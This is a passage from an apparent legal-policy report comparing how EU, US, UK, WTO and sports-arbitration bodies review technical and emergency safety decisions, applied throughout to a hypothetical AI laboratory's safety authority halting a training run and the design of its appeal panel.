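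The annulment did not establish that the powder is harmless. The committee could reconsider the Heinrich study, take account of the clumping and reach the same conclusion. The companies also did not get quick relief. The transition period for the new label ended in October 2021 (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*). An appeal does not normally suspend a General Court ruling, but under EU law it does when that court has annulled a regulation, so the label stayed compulsory for almost four years.

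### Nuclear power and zero risk

Less than six weeks after the titanium dioxide ruling, the General Court decided *Austria v Commission*, rejecting a challenge to another set of technical judgments. The EU lists economic activities that count as environmentally sustainable investments. In 2022 the Commission added some nuclear and gas power to the list, subject to conditions, and Austria asked the court to annul the addition. The Court of Justice of the European Union has published a digest of the judgment.

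Austria argued that the precautionary principle required the Commission to prove beyond reasonable doubt that nuclear power would do no significant harm. The judges replied that this would demand zero risk, and that the Commission did not have to prove beyond doubt that burying high-level waste would be harmless. The Commission's conditions included the EU's rules on reactor safety and radioactive waste, and Austria had not shown a manifest error in the Commission's assessment of the remaining danger.

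The gas criteria looked more vulnerable. The Commission's expert group regarded 100 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour as the scientific limit for an activity that supports the move to a climate-neutral economy. The Commission let some gas plants exceed it, because plants without carbon capture cannot yet meet it. In return it imposed other conditions, such as requiring a new plant to replace one that burns solid or liquid fossil fuel and to cut emissions by at least 55 per cent over its lifetime. The judges accepted this as a way to avoid delay in replacing dirtier plants. The Commission's reason was mostly practical, which suggests that an authority needs less scientific evidence to depart from its experts on what is feasible than on what is dangerous.

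On the same day, the General Court dismissed a case brought by opponents of wind farms, who argued that the Commission should have counted the emissions of the power plants that run when the wind drops. The Commission had considered this and answered that each activity had to be assessed on its own, and that nobody could predict which technologies would fill the gap. One can dispute that answer, but the committee in the titanium dioxide case had given no answer on clumping.

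Precaution helped the authority in *Pfizer* defend a restriction it had imposed, but it did not help Austria, which wanted to force one. A biologist who appealed against a decision to clear an AI model would be in Austria's position. Showing that some doubt remained would not be enough to win, unless the laboratory's rules prevented clearance in cases of doubt. The law may still change, since Vindobona's *Austria Appeals Against Taxonomy Ruling in Dispute over “Green” Nuclear Power* (2025) reports that Austria has taken the case to the Court of Justice.

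### How EU review differs from the US hard look

| Point under review | EU manifest-error review | US hard-look review |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the law | Judges decide afresh | Judges decide afresh, unless Congress left the choice to the agency |
| Technical conclusion | Stands unless the evidence makes it implausible | Stands unless it is too implausible to reflect expertise |
| Supporting evidence | Must be accurate, reliable, consistent and complete | Must not contradict the agency's explanation |
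| Overlooked factor | Grounds for annulment if it was relevant | Grounds for reversal if it was important |
| Objections | The authority may answer them implicitly | The agency must respond to the significant ones |
| Experts' qualifications | Judges may check them | Judges rarely demand more than the statute does |
| Disagreement with its own scientists | Needs reasons of equal scientific weight | Needs a rational explanation |
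| Remedy | Annulment, though judges may preserve some effects | Cancellation, or remand with the order left in force |

US and EU courts would reach the same result on many records. A US court would probably also have rejected the titanium dioxide classification, because the committee had ignored an important aspect of the problem. The EU courts would probably have upheld EPA's ethylene oxide limits, because the agency had a sensible answer to each technical objection.

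EU and US courts are more likely to disagree when the authority has not fully explained its reasoning. In the wind case, the General Court held that the Commission did not have to respond separately to every point, and that its reasons could be implicit as long as those affected could understand the decision and the judges could review it. The US Supreme Court demanded more in *Ohio v. EPA*, where EPA had not explained a step in its reasoning. If Justice Barrett was right that the number of states made no difference to EPA's limits, an EU court might have inferred that from the agency's method.

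Suppose the laboratory's safety authority never mentions textbooks but writes that beginners without the model failed mainly because they could not handle the equipment, a skill people rarely learn from reading. A panel following EU practice could treat that as an answer to the textbook objection. A panel following US practice might do the same, but after *Ohio v. EPA* the authority could not rely on that.

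The EU and US systems differ most in how much weight they give to who did the assessment. If the authority had no statistician, an EU-style panel could cancel the halt without finding any mistake in the statistics. A US-style panel has little power to add to the required procedures, so it would look for an error in the decision itself. It would let the halt stand if the authority had got the statistics right, even by luck.

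US and EU courts could also decide a dispute inside the authority differently. Suppose its biologists advise that the model is below the threshold and its director halts the run anyway. Under US law, the director would need a rational explanation that fitted the evidence, while under *Pfizer*, a director who rejected the biologists' scientific assessment would need evidence as strong as theirs. A director who accepted their assessment but tolerated less risk would have a good chance of being upheld under either system, if the laboratory's rules left that choice to the director.

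## When does an appeal body redo the technical assessment itself?

Courts in the United States and the EU usually defer to agencies on technical conclusions, partly because judges are not scientists. An appeal body whose members know the field has less reason to defer. Several EU agencies have such bodies, and in a dispute over an undersea electricity cable, the EU courts had to decide how closely one of them should review its agency's technical assessment.

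### A cable between England and France

Aquind Ltd, a British company, planned a cable to carry electricity between England and France. EU rules restrict how the owner of such a cable may spend the income from it and require the owner to let other companies use the line. In May 2017 Aquind requested an exemption, which was available only if the project was so risky that nobody would invest without one. The French and British regulators could not agree, so the request went to the EU's Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER).

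ACER refused the exemption in June 2018. According to the General Court's judgment in *Aquind Ltd v European Union Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators* (2020), the agency accepted that Aquind met every other condition but was not convinced about the risk. The cable had recently gained a status that let Aquind ask electricity users in the countries that benefited to share the cost. Aquind had not done so, and ACER therefore could not tell whether the project needed an exemption.

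Aquind appealed the refusal to ACER's Board of Appeal. *Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona* (2022) reproduces the regulation then in force, which allowed the board to "exercise any power which lies within the competence of the Agency" or to send the case back. The board could therefore have granted the exemption itself. It heard evidence from five of Aquind's experts at a hearing and upheld the refusal three weeks later, in October 2018. Because the assessment was complex, the board looked only for a manifest error, as an EU court would have done.

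The General Court ruled in November 2020 that ACER's board of appeal had made an error of law by checking only for manifest errors, and the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed ACER's appeal in March 2023. The regulation did not limit the board to that kind of review. EU legislators had created boards like this one to give companies a quick, cheap and specialised way to challenge technical decisions, and had staffed them with technical experts as well as lawyers. Members of ACER's board must have experience in the energy sector, so the Court considered them able to check the agency's economics and engineering themselves.

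The other reason was that the board is part of the agency. A company in Aquind's position must go to the board before it can go to court, and the court then checks the board's technical conclusions only for manifest error. If the board also checked only for manifest error, the company would get what the Court called a "limited review of a limited review", and nobody but the original decision-makers would examine whether the assessment was right.

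The earlier illustration of a halted training run shows how the tolerances of the two tests add up. Suppose the authority may halt a run only if the chance of danger is at least 50 per cent, and each reviewer accepts an estimate up to 20 points above its own. The board would uphold the halt if its own estimate were 30 per cent, and a court would accept the board's estimate even if the judges' own were only 10 per cent. If the board instead decided the question on its own view, the halt would survive only if the judges' estimate were at least 30 per cent.

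The General Court had also found that the board made a legal error by inventing an extra condition, that Aquind first apply for cost-sharing and be turned down. Campos Sánchez-Bordona disagreed, and the Court of Justice left the question open because the error about the standard of review was enough to annul the decision.

### Nine years without a full review

Aquind won the argument about the standard of review and got nothing from it.

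| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2017 | Aquind requests the exemption |
| June 2018 | ACER refuses |
| October 2018 | The Board of Appeal upholds the refusal after a limited review |
| November 2020 | The General Court annuls the board's decision |
| June 2021 | The board dismisses the reopened appeal because of Brexit |
| March 2023 | The Court of Justice confirms that the board should have carried out a full review |
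| June 2025 | The General Court refuses compensation |
| August 2025 | Aquind appeals against that refusal |

The United Kingdom stopped applying EU law at the end of 2020, six weeks after the General Court's first ruling. The board reopened the case in February 2021 and decided in June that it could no longer rule on a cable to Britain. The General Court later agreed, and ACER's original refusal was never annulled.

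Aquind then sued for its wasted costs and lost profits, estimating its potential income at up to £226 million a year. The General Court rejected the claim in *Aquind Ltd v European Union Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators* (2025) because the board's mistake was understandable, given that the regulation was unclear and the board had little time. The judges also thought it unreasonable to expect the board to reopen the case, hear both sides and complete a full review in the six weeks before Brexit took effect. According to MLex's *Aquind appeals ACER’s interconnector exemption refusal to EU's top court* (2025), the company argues that the judges failed to consider properly how ACER had set out to obstruct the project.

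The case's length makes it look like stronger evidence that full review is slow than it is. The board made its first decision in two months, and since 2019 it has had four months to decide each appeal. Most of the remaining time went on litigation about what kind of review the board owed. That question is now settled. In September 2023, in another case where the closeness of the board's review was in dispute, the General Court (2023) upheld a Polish gas company's challenge to an ACER decision as "manifestly well-founded". A laboratory could avoid the same argument by stating the standard of review in its rules before anyone appeals.

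### What full review means at the chemicals agency

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has an older board of appeal made up of a chair, a lawyer and a technically qualified member. In *BASF Grenzach v ECHA* (2019), the General Court explained how closely the board must review the agency's decisions. ECHA had ordered further safety tests on triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient in soaps and toothpastes, and the manufacturer thought the board should have evaluated the substance again from the beginning.

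The judges disagreed. Because the board's members had scientific expertise, it had to examine whether the manufacturer's arguments showed that the agency was wrong, not just check for manifest errors. It did not have to repeat the agency's evaluation. In a related case decided the same day, the judges also rejected Germany's argument that the board had no right to review the substance of ECHA's scientific evaluations.

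*Full review* in this sense examines a decision more closely than manifest-error review does, but it is not a fresh start, because the appellant still has to identify the error. Suppose the invented laboratory's panel followed ECHA's model. If its technical member was persuaded that the trial tasks were too easy, the panel could overturn the halt even though the safety authority's opposite view was plausible. But the panel would not look for grading mistakes that the project team had not alleged. The boards of appeal at the EU's trade mark office go further and examine an application again on its merits.

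The Court of Justice noted in Aquind's case that the boards at ACER and ECHA differ in their aims, procedures and deadlines, but it did not think these differences justified a looser review at ACER. One difference that would matter a great deal to a safety authority is that an appeal to ECHA's board normally suspends the agency's decision, while an appeal to ACER's does not. Suspension does little harm when the decision orders more tests on a soap ingredient, but it would defeat the purpose of an order to halt a dangerous training run.

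### How two levels of review work in practice

Hancher and Rumpf (2024), in *Balancing Power*, studied appeals against ACER's rules for Europe's electricity networks and found that the two levels of appeal, a specialist board and the courts, worked together badly. Hancher and Rumpf had expected the board to deal with the technical questions, leaving the courts free to clarify the law. But the board tended to strengthen the agency's authority, while the courts restrained it, mostly on procedural grounds. Because an appeal did not suspend the rules, companies and regulators had to keep acting on rules that a court might later annul.

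In one of the two case studies, ACER created a border in 2016 in the electricity market between Austria and Germany, which until then had traded as a single zone. Austria's regulator had asked for changes to the plan, but ACER bypassed the request because the other regulators did not support it. The appeal board approved of this for the sake of effectiveness. Almost three years after ACER's decision, the General Court ruled that the agency had exceeded its powers. The board then sent the matter back without instructions, and the original decision stayed in force until May 2021. By then politicians had settled the dispute.

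Hancher and Rumpf's other case study was Aquind. In both cases, the board first ruled before the EU courts had told it to carry out full reviews, so its support for the agency may partly reflect the looser test it used. Two heavily litigated disputes also cannot show how often the board gets the engineering right. The evidence on delay is stronger, and disputes have continued. Agence Europe's *General Court of EU again annuls decision of European Energy Regulators’ Authority* reports a second defeat for ACER in a dispute with Germany's regulator over how to calculate the capacity of power lines across thirteen countries.

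The board does not hear appeals against some technical decisions. In 2022 ACER temporarily cut the maximum price from about €99,999 to €15,000 per megawatt-hour on the platforms where suppliers sell power at short notice to keep the grid stable. Two suppliers, RWE and Uniper, appealed, but the board refused to hear them because the cap was a general rule that affected every supplier in the same way. The General Court agreed in June 2025. Companies in this position can go directly to court, which saves time, but the judges review technical questions only for manifest error.

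Burelli (2026), in *Judicial Protection in the EU Energy Market*, argues that access to specialist review should depend on how difficult the subject is, since a general rule can be as technical as a decision about one company. A company that is unsure which kind of decision it faces must also pay for two appeals at once. A laboratory would create the same gap if its panel heard appeals only against decisions to halt particular runs. Nobody could then appeal against the adoption of a flawed trial design, even though that design would determine many later findings.

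### The skier and the growth-hormone limit

The Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne hears doping cases de novo, and its panels may consider evidence the first decision-maker never saw. The International Ski Federation had banned Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier, for three years after he tested positive for human growth hormone in 2011. In *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation*, decided in March 2013, three of the court's arbitrators had to judge whether the test was reliable.

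Growth hormone is hard to test for because the body makes it. It enters the blood in about ten pulses a day, and its concentration can be 500 times higher during a pulse than between pulses, so a high level doesn't prove doping. But natural growth hormone is a mixture of several forms, and injecting the artificial version raises the share of one of them. The test therefore measures the ratio between forms, which scientists assume stays fairly stable in someone who has not doped. A laboratory reports a positive result only if the ratio is above a *decision limit* set by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA).

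The arbitrators accepted the test but not the limit. FasterSkier, a skiing news site, explained that WADA was supposed to be 99.99 per cent certain that a positive result was not a false one. That means setting the limit so high that no more than about one clean sample in 10,000 would exceed it. Such a limit is very hard to check directly, because a group of 300 clean athletes has only about a 3 per cent chance of producing even one sample above it. It would take about 30,000 clean samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

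Statisticians therefore fit a curve to the results they have and use it to estimate how rare the extreme ones are, so the estimate depends on the curve they choose. As an invented example, suppose clean athletes have an average ratio of 1.0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.2. If the ratios follow a bell curve, the limit should be 1.74. If they follow a log-normal curve, a common skewed curve, with the same average and spread, about 18 clean samples in 10,000 would exceed 1.74, and the limit should be about 2.05. A few hundred samples would probably show which of these two curves fits better, but other pairs of curves agree closely in the middle and differ only at the extremes.

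A limit also depends on the data used to set it. If WADA removes high results because it suspects those athletes of doping, the limit falls and more innocent athletes may test positive, but keeping those results may make the limit too high to catch anyone. The arbitrators were not satisfied with the number of samples, the exclusion of some results or the evidence for the chosen curves.

They reached that view only after a long inquiry. They heard scientists from both sides, including a statistician, over three days in June 2012. In August they sent the federation two questions about how WADA had set the limits, and in November they sent eight more. The last written comments arrived in February 2013.

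The federation had to prove doping to the panel's "comfortable satisfaction", a standard between more likely than not and beyond reasonable doubt. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, the panel thought many factors suggested that Veerpalu had taken the hormone, but it overturned the ban because the federation had not shown that the limits were sound. The de novo hearing let the arbitrators find this gap in the evidence but didn't give them the data to calculate a better limit, so they decided the case on the burden of proof. Under a "cannot rule out" rule like OpenAI's, the same doubt would have helped the authority.

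### Presuming that the limits are valid

The federation had lost because of statistics it did not produce. According to a legal note on Mondaq, the arbitrators blamed WADA. The decision also threatened other cases that relied on the same limits. In the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2014/A/3488 WADA vs Juha Lallukka*, WADA appealed against a ruling that had cleared a Finnish skier largely on the basis of Veerpalu's case. By then WADA had further studies to support the limits, and the arbitrators banned Lallukka for two years.

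Since 2015, the World Anti-Doping Code has required panels to presume that a testing method or decision limit is scientifically valid if WADA approved it after the required scientific review. The 2015 edition required both consultation with the relevant scientists and peer review, while the 2021 edition requires only one of the two. An athlete can still challenge the method or limit but must first notify WADA, which may join the case and can require the panel to appoint a scientific expert.

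The presumption matters a lot when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose the arbitrators think there is a 40 per cent chance that a limit is unsound. Without the presumption, the federation would probably fail to satisfy them that it is sound. With the presumption, the athlete loses, because to rebut it the athlete must show that the limit is more likely than not to be unsound. Veerpalu would therefore have had a much weaker case after 2015.

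The rule makes sense because without it, every federation would have to defend the same statistics in every case, and different panels might reach different conclusions about the same number. But athletes rarely have the data or the money to disprove a limit, and the organisation that approves the limits also wants to catch dopers. The presumption is therefore fair only if the approval process tests the limits seriously. Peer reviewers with the raw data may find the kind of flaw that worried the arbitrators, but a short consultation probably would not.

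A laboratory could adopt a similar presumption for any test design that outside scientists approved before anyone used it on a model. The project team could still argue that graders had marked the work wrongly, but it would need strong evidence to claim that the tasks were too easy. This rule would suit a test that stays in use for years, but AI developers replace their tests so often that a laboratory might retire one before the outside scientists had finished reviewing it.

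### Beef, hormones and minority science

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may restrict imports to protect health, but they must base the restriction on a risk assessment. In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on beef from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from its dispute panels, held that a panel should neither repeat a government's assessment nor simply accept it. A government could rely on a minority opinion, as long as it came from qualified and respected scientists and reasonably supported the restriction.

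Europe still lost, because most of its studies examined whether hormones can cause cancer in general, not whether the traces left in meat do. One expert had estimated that treated beef would cause about one case of breast cancer among a million women, but the estimate did not come from the expert's own research on meat residues, and the Appellate Body did not think it was enough to justify the ban.

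Europe commissioned new studies and adopted a revised ban in 2003. The United States and Canada kept their retaliatory tariffs, so Europe brought its own case, *Continued Suspension* (2008). A panel questioned several scientists and ruled against Europe, largely because most of them, or those who gave the fullest reasons, disagreed with Europe's assessment. The Appellate Body reversed the ruling, finding that the panel had in effect made its own risk assessment by choosing between experts. It said the panel should have asked the experts whether Europe's view had respectable scientific support.

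A panel must identify the scientific opinion behind a measure and check that it comes from qualified people who used sound methods. It must also check that the government's reasoning is coherent and that the government's conclusions justify the measure. The panel may consult experts on all these points, but it may not ask them what they would have concluded themselves.

Suppose four of the safety authority's six biologists think the hypothetical laboratory's model is below the threshold, but the authority's director halts the run on the advice of the other two. A WTO-style panel would uphold the halt if those two had used a sound method and their conclusion supported the order. A panel with the powers of ECHA's board could side with the majority. The WTO approach therefore protects a cautious authority, but if the laboratory used it for every appeal, it would also protect a director who cleared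 a model on the advice of two biologists when the other four considered it dangerous.

The Appellate Body also criticised the choice of experts. Two had helped prepare the international evaluations that Europe's new assessment contradicted, so they were partly judging their own work. An appeal panel for AI would easily run into the same problem because there are so few specialists to choose from. The Appellate Body did not decide whether the new ban was lawful. Europe and the United States settled their part of the dispute in 2009 with a deal on beef imports.

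### What justifies a closer look

| Appeal body | Technical members | Can it replace the decision? | How closely it reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACER's Board of Appeal | Yes, from the energy sector | Until 2019; now it can only confirm or send back | Full review |
| ECHA's Board of Appeal | One of three | Yes | Full review of the errors alleged |
| Court of Arbitration for Sport | No, but it hears experts | Yes | De novo |
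| WTO panel | Usually none, but it can appoint experts | No | Is there respectable scientific support? |

The Court of Justice gave great weight to expertise in Aquind's case, but the arbitrators in Veerpalu's case reviewed the science more closely than ACER's board had, even though they were lawyers. They could do so because they had time, good witnesses and a narrow task. Finding that nobody has justified a number takes less knowledge than choosing a better one. A panel of lawyers advised by a statistician could therefore decide whether the laboratory's trial supported the safety authority's finding, but it would need biologists among its members to safely make its own finding.

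An appeal body does not need the power to replace a decision in order to review it fully. ACER's appeal board lost that power in 2019 but must still carry out a full review, because finding a mistake is useful even if someone else has to correct it. A panel that does write its own order, however, cannot do so responsibly without a close review.

A panel cannot review a finding closely without access to the evidence. The arbitrators in Lausanne needed two rounds of written questions to learn how WADA had set its limits, and a panel reviewing a threshold finding would need at least the transcripts, the individual grades and the rules for excluding results. If security rules keep the transcripts from the panel, it can still check the authority's reasoning and ask whether qualified scientists support it, as a WTO panel would. But it should not replace the finding with its own, because it would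 have less evidence than the authority had.

An appeal body's independence also matters more when it reviews decisions more closely. ACER funds its appeal board from its own budget, but the regulation protects the members' independence, and a company that distrusts them can still go to court. A laboratory's panel might be the last chance to correct a mistake, so it has reason to review decisions closely. But if the executives who want the training run to continue also choose the panel's members, letting the panel redo the assessment would give those executives a way to overrule the safety authority.

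## How are emergency safety stops reviewed, and does later evidence count?

An official who thinks a staircase is about to collapse can't wait for an inquiry like the one in Veerpalu's case, where the arbitrators took months to examine one doping test. Many legal systems therefore review an emergency stop in two stages. Soon after the stop, a judge or tribunal quickly checks whether it may stay in force for now, usually deferring to the official. A fuller hearing later decides whether the stop was right.

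The quick check can be lenient because it only decides whether the halt stays in place until the hearing. Suppose that lifting a justified halt for a month would do ten times as much harm as keeping an unjustified one. A reviewer who wanted to minimise expected harm would keep the halt if there was more than a one-in-eleven chance that it was justified. That threshold would be too low for a long halt, but the hearing will soon supply better evidence.

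### Grounding a pilot

The U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders* allows the head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to issue orders immediately, "with or without notice", if he or she believes air safety requires it. The FAA uses emergency orders to suspend or revoke pilots' certificates. Pilots can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, but they must surrender their certificates while they wait, according to NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*.

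The deadlines below come mainly from part 821 of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Congress set the two-day limit for petitions and the five-day and 60-day limits for the NTSB's rulings.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Pilot petitions against the claim of emergency | 2 days after receiving the order |
| FAA replies | 2 days after the pilot serves the petition |
| Judge rules on the emergency | 5 days after the NTSB receives the petition |
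| Pilot appeals against the order itself | 10 days after the FAA serves it |
| Hearing before a judge | 30 days after the NTSB dockets the appeal |
| Either side appeals to the full Board | 2 days after the judge's oral decision |
| Board makes its final decision | 60 days after the pilot's original appeal |

At the first stage, the judge holds no hearing and assumes that the FAA's factual allegations are true. The judge then asks whether suspending the order during the appeal would probably compromise aviation safety. If so, the order stays in force. Neither side can appeal this ruling, although the full Board may later comment on it to guide future judges.

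Suppose the FAA revokes a pilot's certificate for refusing a drug test, and the pilot says nobody asked for one. The denial helps little at this stage, because the judge assumes the refusal happened. The NTSB's notice in the Federal Register (2003) lists refusing a drug test among the kinds of conduct that ordinarily justify immediate action. A pilot accused of a minor paperwork lapse has a better chance, because the lapse could be real and still pose no danger over the next month.

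The denial becomes the main issue at the full hearing, which typically lasts a day or two. The FAA must show that its charges are more likely than not true, and the judge hears witnesses from both sides. The parties can submit new evidence until the record closes. After that, the Board will reconsider its decision only for evidence that the party could not have discovered earlier with due diligence.

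The short timetable mainly protects the pilot, who may waive it to gain time to prepare. But if the judge has suspended the order in the meantime, the pilot needs the FAA's consent to waive the timetable entirely, because delay then hurts the FAA.

### Why the judge assumes the allegations are true

The NTSB now defers less to the FAA on whether a situation is urgent, but it defers as much as before on the facts. In 1980 a federal appeals court held that judges should reject the FAA's claim of an emergency only if it was arbitrary. When Congress gave the NTSB power to review such claims in 2000, the Board at first used the same test. It dropped that test in 2003, reasoning that it had its own expertise in aviation safety and should be able to overrule the FAA when it simply disagreed about the risk. The EU courts made much the same argument about expert members in the Aquind case.

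Pilots' groups and the aviation industry also wanted the Board to stop assuming the allegations were true. NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012) records their complaints. One trade group said the assumption "effectively swallows the rule". Another wanted a presumption that the pilot could rebut, and a transport union wanted the FAA to show that it would probably win, as a party seeking an injunction must.

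The NTSB replied that its four judges covered the whole country and could not arrange a hearing and write a reasoned decision within five days. Holding a hearing on every petition would also make it miss the 60-day limit for the appeal itself. Telephone hearings would be quicker, but judges would find it harder to tell whether a witness was honest. The NTSB did agree that judges must consider relevant evidence on whether there was an emergency, such as sworn statements attached to the petition.

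This is a good reason not to hold hearings, but a weaker reason to ignore documents. If a single laboratory record disproves the charge, a judge could read it in an hour. A presumption that the pilot could rebut with documents would deal with such cases without calling witnesses.

If the hypothetical laboratory copied the aviation rules, its panel would provisionally accept that 12 of 30 beginners succeeded with the model and 5 of 30 without it, along with the safety authority's interpretation of those results. The project team would have to save its complaint about easy tasks for the full hearing. But it could argue immediately that the model runs on an isolated system that outsiders can't reach, so a few more weeks of training would endanger nobody. The authority might answer that the model could be stolen, or that the dangerous part of the training was still to come.

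The 30-day limit makes the assumption tolerable, so a laboratory that adopted the quick check without the prompt hearing would treat its project teams worse than the FAA treats pilots.

### What the Pilot's Bill of Rights changed

Before 2012, according to the U.S. Code (2009), the NTSB did not have to accept the FAA's findings of fact, but it had to follow the FAA's interpretations of aviation law and its published penalty guidance unless these were arbitrary or unlawful. A pilot could therefore prove what happened in the cockpit and still lose because of how the FAA read its own rule. U.S. Congress' *Pilot's Bill of Rights* (2012) removed both requirements in a section whose title includes "elimination of deference", though the NTSB may still find the FAA's reading persuasive.

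This was deference by one agency to another, and Congress removed it twelve years before the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in the courts.

The Act also gave pilots who lose before the Board a new right to ask a federal trial court for "full independent review" of both the order and the decision to make it effective immediately. The emergency order normally stays in force until that court rules, so a pilot may get three fairly thorough reviews of the facts without being allowed to fly in the meantime.

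The FAA must now also let pilots see the releasable parts of its investigative report and any air traffic data that would help their defence. It must then normally wait 30 days before acting, except in an emergency. In an emergency, the pilot therefore loses time to prepare as well as the certificate, which is a reason to review the claim of emergency separately.

### "Adequate evidence" at nuclear sites

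The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if someone broke the rules wilfully. The recipient can ask a presiding officer, often a board of three judges, to lift the immediate effect before the main hearing. Under the eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, the recipient must argue that the order lacks "adequate evidence" and rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The FRONTIER Act, an American AI bill, uses the same phrase.

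When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed the test in 1990, it compared adequate evidence to the probable cause that police need for an arrest or a search warrant. *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (NRC, 2015) quotes a fuller definition from a 2005 case, which requires evidence that is reliable, probative and "substantial (but not preponderant)". The evidence need not show that the charge is more likely than not to be true. NRC staff must have such evidence for both the violation and either wilfulness or a need to act at once.

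The recipient must first produce some evidence that the order is unfounded, and the staff must then persuade the judges otherwise. The staff normally have five days to answer. The judges may hear live witnesses if that would help, but the parties cannot demand documents from each other for this purpose.

The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *In the Matter of Safety Light Corporation* (2005) left in place the immediate suspension of a company's two licences to hold radioactive materials. The NRC staff failed the adequate-evidence test in the Board's *In the Matter of Joseph Shea* (2020), which concerned an order banning Shea from NRC-licensed work. According to the law-firm briefing *Nuclear Employer Alert*, the majority called adequate evidence "not an onerous burden". But the rule Shea was accused of breaking covered only deliberate misconduct, so the staff needed some evidence that he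 had acted knowingly, not just carelessly.

Shea would probably have lost under the aviation test, because the judge would have assumed that Shea knew what he was doing. The nuclear judges look at the evidence for the charge itself, which gives the recipient a better chance of winning the first stage. But winning helps the recipient less, because the judges cannot suspend an order while they consider the request, and a decision to remove its immediate effect does nothing until the Commission acts on it. A ruling in the staff's favour is the agency's final decision on immediate effect.

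The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reasoned that slow witnesses were not a worry because the public stays protected during any delay. The burden of the delay falls on the person under the order. The Commission expected rulings within about 15 days, but Shea waited six weeks for his.

The test would do little to help the project team in the invented laboratory. If the team proved that the graders had wrongly passed three beginners, nine would still have succeeded with the model, compared with five without it. That is weak evidence, but it is more than mere suspicion. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the team's chances would be even worse, and the panel would do better to spend its few days on whether the halt has to start now.

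### Mine inspectors

US mine inspectors can order miners out when they find an imminent danger, which Congress defined as a condition or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before it can be corrected. The mine's operator may ask an independent review commission for a hearing, but there is no quick preliminary review, and the statute forbids both the commission and the courts to suspend the order in the meantime.

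Judges instead allow for haste at the main hearing. In *Old Ben Coal* (1975), a federal appeals court called the inspector's position precarious and held that judges must support the inspector's decision unless there is evidence of an abuse of discretion or authority. The review commission has followed this approach, but its judges need not accept an inspector's mere impression of danger. They ask whether the inspector investigated reasonably under the circumstances, and whether the facts known or reasonably available at the time justified the order.

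Courts do not always defer to officials acting in an emergency. In *Judicial Review of Emergency Administration* (2022), LeClercq studied 51 lower federal court rulings on US agencies' responses to the Covid-19 pandemic and found that judges ruled against the agency in nearly 63 per cent of them. Agencies had often failed to explain contrary evidence or to justify their timing. But many of the measures, such as visa suspensions and rules on small-business loans, were not expert safety findings, and LeClercq found that agencies were often carrying out presidential orders. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat an engineer's emergency closure of a mine.

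### Corroded stairways in the North Sea

British law has an even simpler emergency power. A health and safety inspector who believes an activity risks serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice, which bans the activity until someone removes the risk. The ban can start immediately, and ignoring it is a crime. The employer can appeal to an employment tribunal, which can choose to suspend the notice while it considers the appeal.

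In April 2013 an inspector named Conner and three specialist colleagues visited an offshore installation run by Chevron North Sea, which people reached mainly by helicopter. The inspectors thought corrosion had weakened the stairways and walkways to the landing deck so much that someone might fall through. One of them tested a panel by hitting it with a firefighting axe. Conner served a prohibition notice.

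Chevron appealed in May. In July it had the metalwork taken off the installation for testing, and an expert reported the results the following March. Everything passed the British Standard strength test except the panel that the inspector had hit with an axe. That panel might well have passed too if it had been tested before he hit it, but nobody could tell afterwards.

The tribunal would have upheld the notice, with some changes, on the information that Conner had or should have had. But it concluded from the later tests that there had been no risk of serious injury. It thought it was entitled to use those tests, so it cancelled the notice.

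Scotland's appeal court, the Inner House, agreed. But in 2015 the Court of Appeal in England had confined tribunals to what the inspector knew or ought to have known, in a case called *Rotary Yorkshire*. The inspector therefore took the dispute to London, where the UK Supreme Court's *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018) settled it. (The case has nothing to do with Chevron deference.)

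Both sides accepted that the tribunal must form its own view of the facts, with due regard to the inspector's expertise, and must assess the risk as it stood on the day of the notice. They disagreed only about whether the tribunal could use later evidence to work out what that risk had been.

### The inspector's arguments

The inspector relied on the reasoning in *Rotary Yorkshire* that an inspector may be right to fear a danger that turns out not to have existed. On that reasoning, if the inspector had a duty to serve the notice, a tribunal should not later question the notice because of facts that nobody could have known. The Inner House had replied that this would prevent an employer from winning by proving that the inspector had the facts wrong, which is the point of many factual appeals.

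Lady Black, writing for all five justices, found no clear answer in the words of the statute, so she looked at the scheme as a whole. She reasoned that the inspector's opinion is enough to create the notice, but that the employer appeals against the notice, not the opinion. On appeal, the opinion is one piece of evidence about whether the stairs were dangerous. If other evidence shows that they were not, the notice should be cancelled, even though the inspector was "fully justified" in serving it.

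The inspector also stressed the need for inspectors to act promptly. Lady Black saw no reason for later evidence to deter them, because losing an appeal on such evidence implies no criticism. Inspectors might even feel freer to act if they knew that a tribunal could correct their mistakes, though both this and the opposite fear are guesses about psychology. Her firmer point was that a pending appeal does not weaken the notice. The notice takes effect at once, and an employer who ignores it commits a crime even if the tribunal later cancels it.

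Another worry was that employers would take less care over safety records if they could commission tests afterwards. Lady Black thought the disruption caused by a notice was reason enough for employers to be ready to show an inspector straight away that their premises were safe. She answered concerns about delay and cost by pointing out that employers must appeal within 21 days, that the tribunal controls the timetable, and that an employer under a ban wants a quick result. That answer fits the facts of the case poorly, since Chevron's expert report came eleven months after the notice.

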